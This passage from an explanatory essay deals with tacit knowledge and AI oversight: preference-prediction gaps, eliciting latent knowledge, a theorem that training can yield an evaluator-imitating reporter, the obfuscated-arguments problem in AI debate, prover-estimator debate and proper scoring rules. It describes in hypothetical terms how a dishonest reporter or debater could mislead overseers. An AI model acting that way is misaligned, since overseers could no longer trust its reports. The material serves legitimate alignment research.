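| Peer review and creative writing | 34–39% |
| Software | 8–28%, depending on the task |
| Mathematics | 8–26%, depending on the task |
| Law and journalism | 15% or less |
| Humour (votes on jokes) | About 15% |

Programs alone captured between 13% and 80% of predictable preference. The researchers had expected humour to be among the hardest fields to put into words, but criteria such as misdirection worked well. For humour, programs captured only 34% of what the criteria could.

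The gaps do not seem to exist only because the researchers missed some good criteria. On the story task, going from 8 criteria to 144 raised the score from 60.7% to 66.5%, and they estimated that further searching would never take it beyond 66.8%. Better instructions, stronger judges and other ways of combining the criteria did not close the gaps either.

The full predictor may also have used clues unrelated to quality, such as the time of day a story was posted. Its score on stories fell from 79% towards an estimated limit of 73% as the researchers controlled for up to 70 such clues. If 73% is right, the written criteria captured over 70% of predictable preference rather than 57%. A gap remains, but its size depends heavily on which clues count as irrelevant.

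Spangher and colleagues rightly decline to call the remainder tacit knowledge, because they have only ruled out some other explanations for it. They didn't ask the voters, editors and reviewers for their reasons, so nobody knows what those people could have said. Also, a pattern in the votes of thousands of readers may not be something any one reader knows. Gaps were larger where more people took part in each judgement (a correlation of 0.46), which fits Collins's idea of collective tacit knowledge but would also fit a pattern that exists only in the combined judgements. When two annotators read texts that scored high on the full predictor but not on the criteria, they could often name what the texts had in common, such as clear writing, a twist or a new idea, but found it harder to explain those qualities any further.

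Leaving out the remainder, whatever it is, changes decisions. The full predictor picked the most cited paper from a group 17 percentage points more often than the articulable one did. When the two picked different papers and one was right, the full predictor was right 4.4 times as often as the articulable one. Its advantage was 7 percentage points in picking the accepted answer to a question on a mathematics website.

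### What is Alice thinking?

Spangher and colleagues could measure these losses because they had a record of what people chose. Many questions have no such record. Paul Christiano gives the example of a model that predicts what a woman called Alice will say next. Trainers can check each prediction by waiting for her to speak. The model may build a detailed picture of her thoughts in order to predict well, but it might still be unable to answer "What is Alice thinking?" because it has only been trained to predict her words.

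Trainers can't simply teach a model to report what Alice is thinking, because they don't know themselves. They could reward answers that sound plausible and fit what she says, but a model could get that reward by predicting what the trainers would believe. They could also ask the model what she would say in various situations and draw their own conclusions, but this would only indirectly reveal how the model represents her.

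Christiano calls such information inaccessible. By his definition, information is accessible if trainers can check it, or if a model that learns to give checkable answers also reports it correctly without further training. A model that learned to forecast tomorrow's weather by simulating the atmosphere might forecast next month's by running the simulation for longer. A model is less likely to report Alice's thoughts correctly without further training, since it would need extra machinery to turn its representation of them into a description.

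Human intuition raises the same difficulty. A programmer who feels that some code will be hard to maintain may be unable to justify the feeling except by saying that her feelings about code have usually been right. Researchers can sometimes create the missing record for a model by planting a preference or changing an activation, but then they know the right answer only about what they planted or changed.

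### What perfect feedback cannot guarantee

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove that having the right answer to every question asked during training would not guarantee an honest reporter. They call an answer honest if it is the one the system considers most probable. A football referee who calls a player offside because he relies on a mistaken linesman is honest but wrong.

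In one example, a system learns from an engineer's labels, all of which are right, to tell whether computer code is correct. A system that reports its own beliefs and one that predicts the engineer's opinion both score perfectly in training. Their answers differ only when a bug is too subtle for the engineer to notice.

The theorem generalizes this to any evaluator who is right throughout training but would be wrong in some situation outside it. If the training procedure does not favor any one of the systems that perform perfectly in training, it may produce the one that imitates the evaluator. A companion theorem covers evaluators who make predictable mistakes during training. Imitating the evaluator then earns more reward than honesty, so every fully capable system ends up imitating.

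The main theorem follows almost directly from its assumptions, since a procedure that does not distinguish between two systems can produce either. Christiano, Cotra and Xu had made the same point informally about the guarded diamond. The theorem is still useful because it shows which assumptions someone would have to avoid.

The theorem shows that training is not certain to produce an honest reporter, but it doesn't show how often training would fail. A procedure that produced an honest reporter 999 times in 1,000 would be consistent with it. Real training procedures are also unlikely to favour honest and dishonest reporters equally, because gradient descent reaches some solutions more easily than others. If a system needs less machinery to report its own beliefs than to model an evaluator, training may usually lead to honesty. Even then, trainers who saw only the answers couldn't tell which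 kind of system they had.

Friedl and colleagues suggest basing feedback partly on what happens inside the model, as well as on its behaviour. The theorem doesn't rule out this approach. A system that predicts the engineer's opinion has to represent that opinion somewhere, and trainers might be able to detect this. But a tool that described the system's beliefs would itself need to be checked, and the descriptions produced by existing tools contain many made-up claims.

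The theorem also assumes that the system and its questioners divide the world into the same variables, so that every question refers to something the system represents. Tacit knowledge may not meet this condition. If nothing inside a system corresponds to "hard to maintain", it is unclear what would count as an honest answer to a question about it.

### One wrong step in a thousand

Some researchers hope to get right answers to harder questions by having two AI systems debate them. The debaters break a hard claim into smaller ones until a person can judge what is left. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe trials in which people argued about physics problems in front of human judges. They found that a dishonest debater could often construct an argument with a fatal flaw that was very hard to locate, which they call the obfuscated arguments problem.

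Suppose a debater splits the argument for a false claim into 1,000 plausible steps, one of which is wrong. His opponent, an expert, knows the claim is false but can't tell which step fails. A judge who checks one step at random has one chance in 1,000 of finding the error, and he would need to check 500 different steps to have an even chance.

The expert can say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong. A dishonest opponent could say the same about a sound argument, and the two cases would look almost the same to the judge. The judge also cannot trust a long argument just because each step looks safe. If each of 1,000 steps independently has a 99.9% chance of being right, the chance that all are right is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%.

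Someone can know that a conclusion is false without being able to find the flaw in the argument for it. This can happen with large numbers, because fast tests can show that a number has factors without finding any. A dishonest debater could claim that a number hundreds of digits long is prime when it is really the product of two large primes. The debater could then divide the possible factors up to its square root into 1,000 ranges and assert that each one contains no factor. Both debaters can run the test and know that one of these assertions is false, but neither can work out which. Barnes and Christiano think a judge could probably learn to spot this trick, but they could find no such giveaway in the arguments about physics.

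Follow-up questions recover much of what surgeons leave out, but they would not help this expert, because she doesn't know where the error is. Her confidence may come from concepts and instincts she built up over years and that have served her well. Barnes and Christiano think experts are justified in being 90% confident far more often than they can write out an argument that a layperson could check. Even an honest expert may have to give the judge an argument unlike the reasoning that convinced her, leaving that reasoning tacit.

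### Making the prover find the error

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changed the rules of debate so that the opponent no longer has to find the wrong step. One system, the prover, argues for a claim, and another, the estimator, estimates how likely its parts are to be true.

1. The prover splits the claim into a few smaller claims.
2. The estimator assigns probabilities to the smaller claims.
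3. The prover picks one of them to examine next, and bets that the estimator's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
4. The prover splits the chosen claim in turn, and the process repeats until the claim is small enough for a person to judge.

Each round is scored by comparing the estimator's probability for a claim with the probability implied by its estimates for the parts or, in the last round, with the person's verdict. The prover gains if the estimator was wrong in the direction the prover bet on, and loses if the error was in the other direction.

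Suppose the prover splits its 1,000 steps into ten groups of 100, one of which contains the wrong step. The estimator can treat each group as equally likely to be the faulty one and so assign each a 90% chance of being sound. If the prover picks a group at random and bets that 90% is too low, it gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so on average it gains nothing. Splitting the group further does not help. To gain on average, the prover would need to be able to locate its own error.

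Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any prover there is an estimator that can compete with it in this way without using vastly more computation. But their upper bound on the estimator's computation grows roughly eightfold with each extra part the prover splits a claim into per round, so the prover can use only a few parts at a time. The proof also uses the right answers to construct the estimator. Nobody would have those answers in practice, so trainers would have to hope that ordinary training found an equally good estimator.

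Honest provers pay for this protection. An estimator can attack a true claim by making many of its parts look slightly doubtful, and the prover can be sure of winning only if its argument is *stable*. In the corrected definition, from a July 2026 revision, an argument is stable to degree ρ if the following holds for every ε:

if each part has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρ × ε of being wrong

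Smaller values of ρ are better. Suppose 400 of 600 studies find that a drug works, and the claim is that most studies support it. At least 100 of the 400 favourable studies, or a quarter, would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. If each study has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a 0.4% chance of being wrong. For a chain of 1,000 steps that must all hold, ρ is 1,000, and a 0.1% chance of error at each step could make the conclusion certain to be false.

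When the argument for a claim is unstable, a false claim still loses on average, but a true one may lose too. Someone who knows a claim is true but can argue for it only through a long chain of essential steps may be unable to win. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest leaving mathematical claims of this kind to software that checks formal proofs. Stability also affects how many debates training takes. With three rounds and ten parts per round, picking parts at random would take around 10³ = 1,000 debates to expose a single error, while with ρ at 4, useful feedback should take on the order of 4³ = 64.

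An intuition that draws on thousands of weak cues may be poorly suited to this protocol, even though no single cue matters much. If 5,100 cues favour a conclusion and 4,900 oppose it, errors in 100 of the 5,100 are enough to produce a tie, so ρ is about 51. The debate must also end with a claim that a person can judge, but a person may not be able to recognise a cue at all. The results are theoretical so far, and the researchers leave the question of whether real debates are stable enough to future experiments.

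### Reporting only an answer and a confidence

The report can be much shorter if it leaves out the grounds for the answer. The system reports its answers and how confident it is in each, and someone compares them with the outcomes. A whole-number percentage takes 7 bits, compared with 40,000 for the weights of all the cues.

The scoring has to reward honesty about confidence. Barnes and Christiano point out that if the more convincing probability wins the debate, someone who claims 99.99% when the honest figure is 98% will come out ahead 98% of the time. Their remedy was a proper scoring rule, which gives a forecaster the best expected score for stating the probability she believes. Under one simple rule, the penalty is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for true and 0 for false.

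| What she says | Penalty if it rains | Penalty if it stays dry | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The forecaster does best by saying 70%. After many forecasts, listeners can also check whether it rained on about 70% of the days when she said 70%, without knowing anything about clouds or how she reads them.

A track record is enough when there are many similar cases, the outcomes are known soon, and the next case resembles the earlier ones. A hatchery can rely on a chick sexer who cannot explain her judgments, because each chick's sex becomes obvious as it grows. A company could treat a programmer's hunches about code the same way if it recorded which code later caused trouble.

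A track record is weak evidence about an unfamiliar case, and there can be no track record for what Alice is thinking. If an evaluator's verdicts stand in for outcomes, the system is rewarded for reporting how likely the evaluator is to agree, which is the same problem as in the theorem. Friedl and colleagues add that scoring rules encourage honesty from a forecaster who is being scored, whereas people want a system that also answers honestly when no reward depends on the answer. A confidence figure also doesn't help someone decide whether a case is an exception. A doctor who hears "80% likely to be cancer" from a system with a good record can order more tests. But if she knows something about the patient that the system may have missed, she can't tell whether to adjust the 80% without knowing what the system already took into account.
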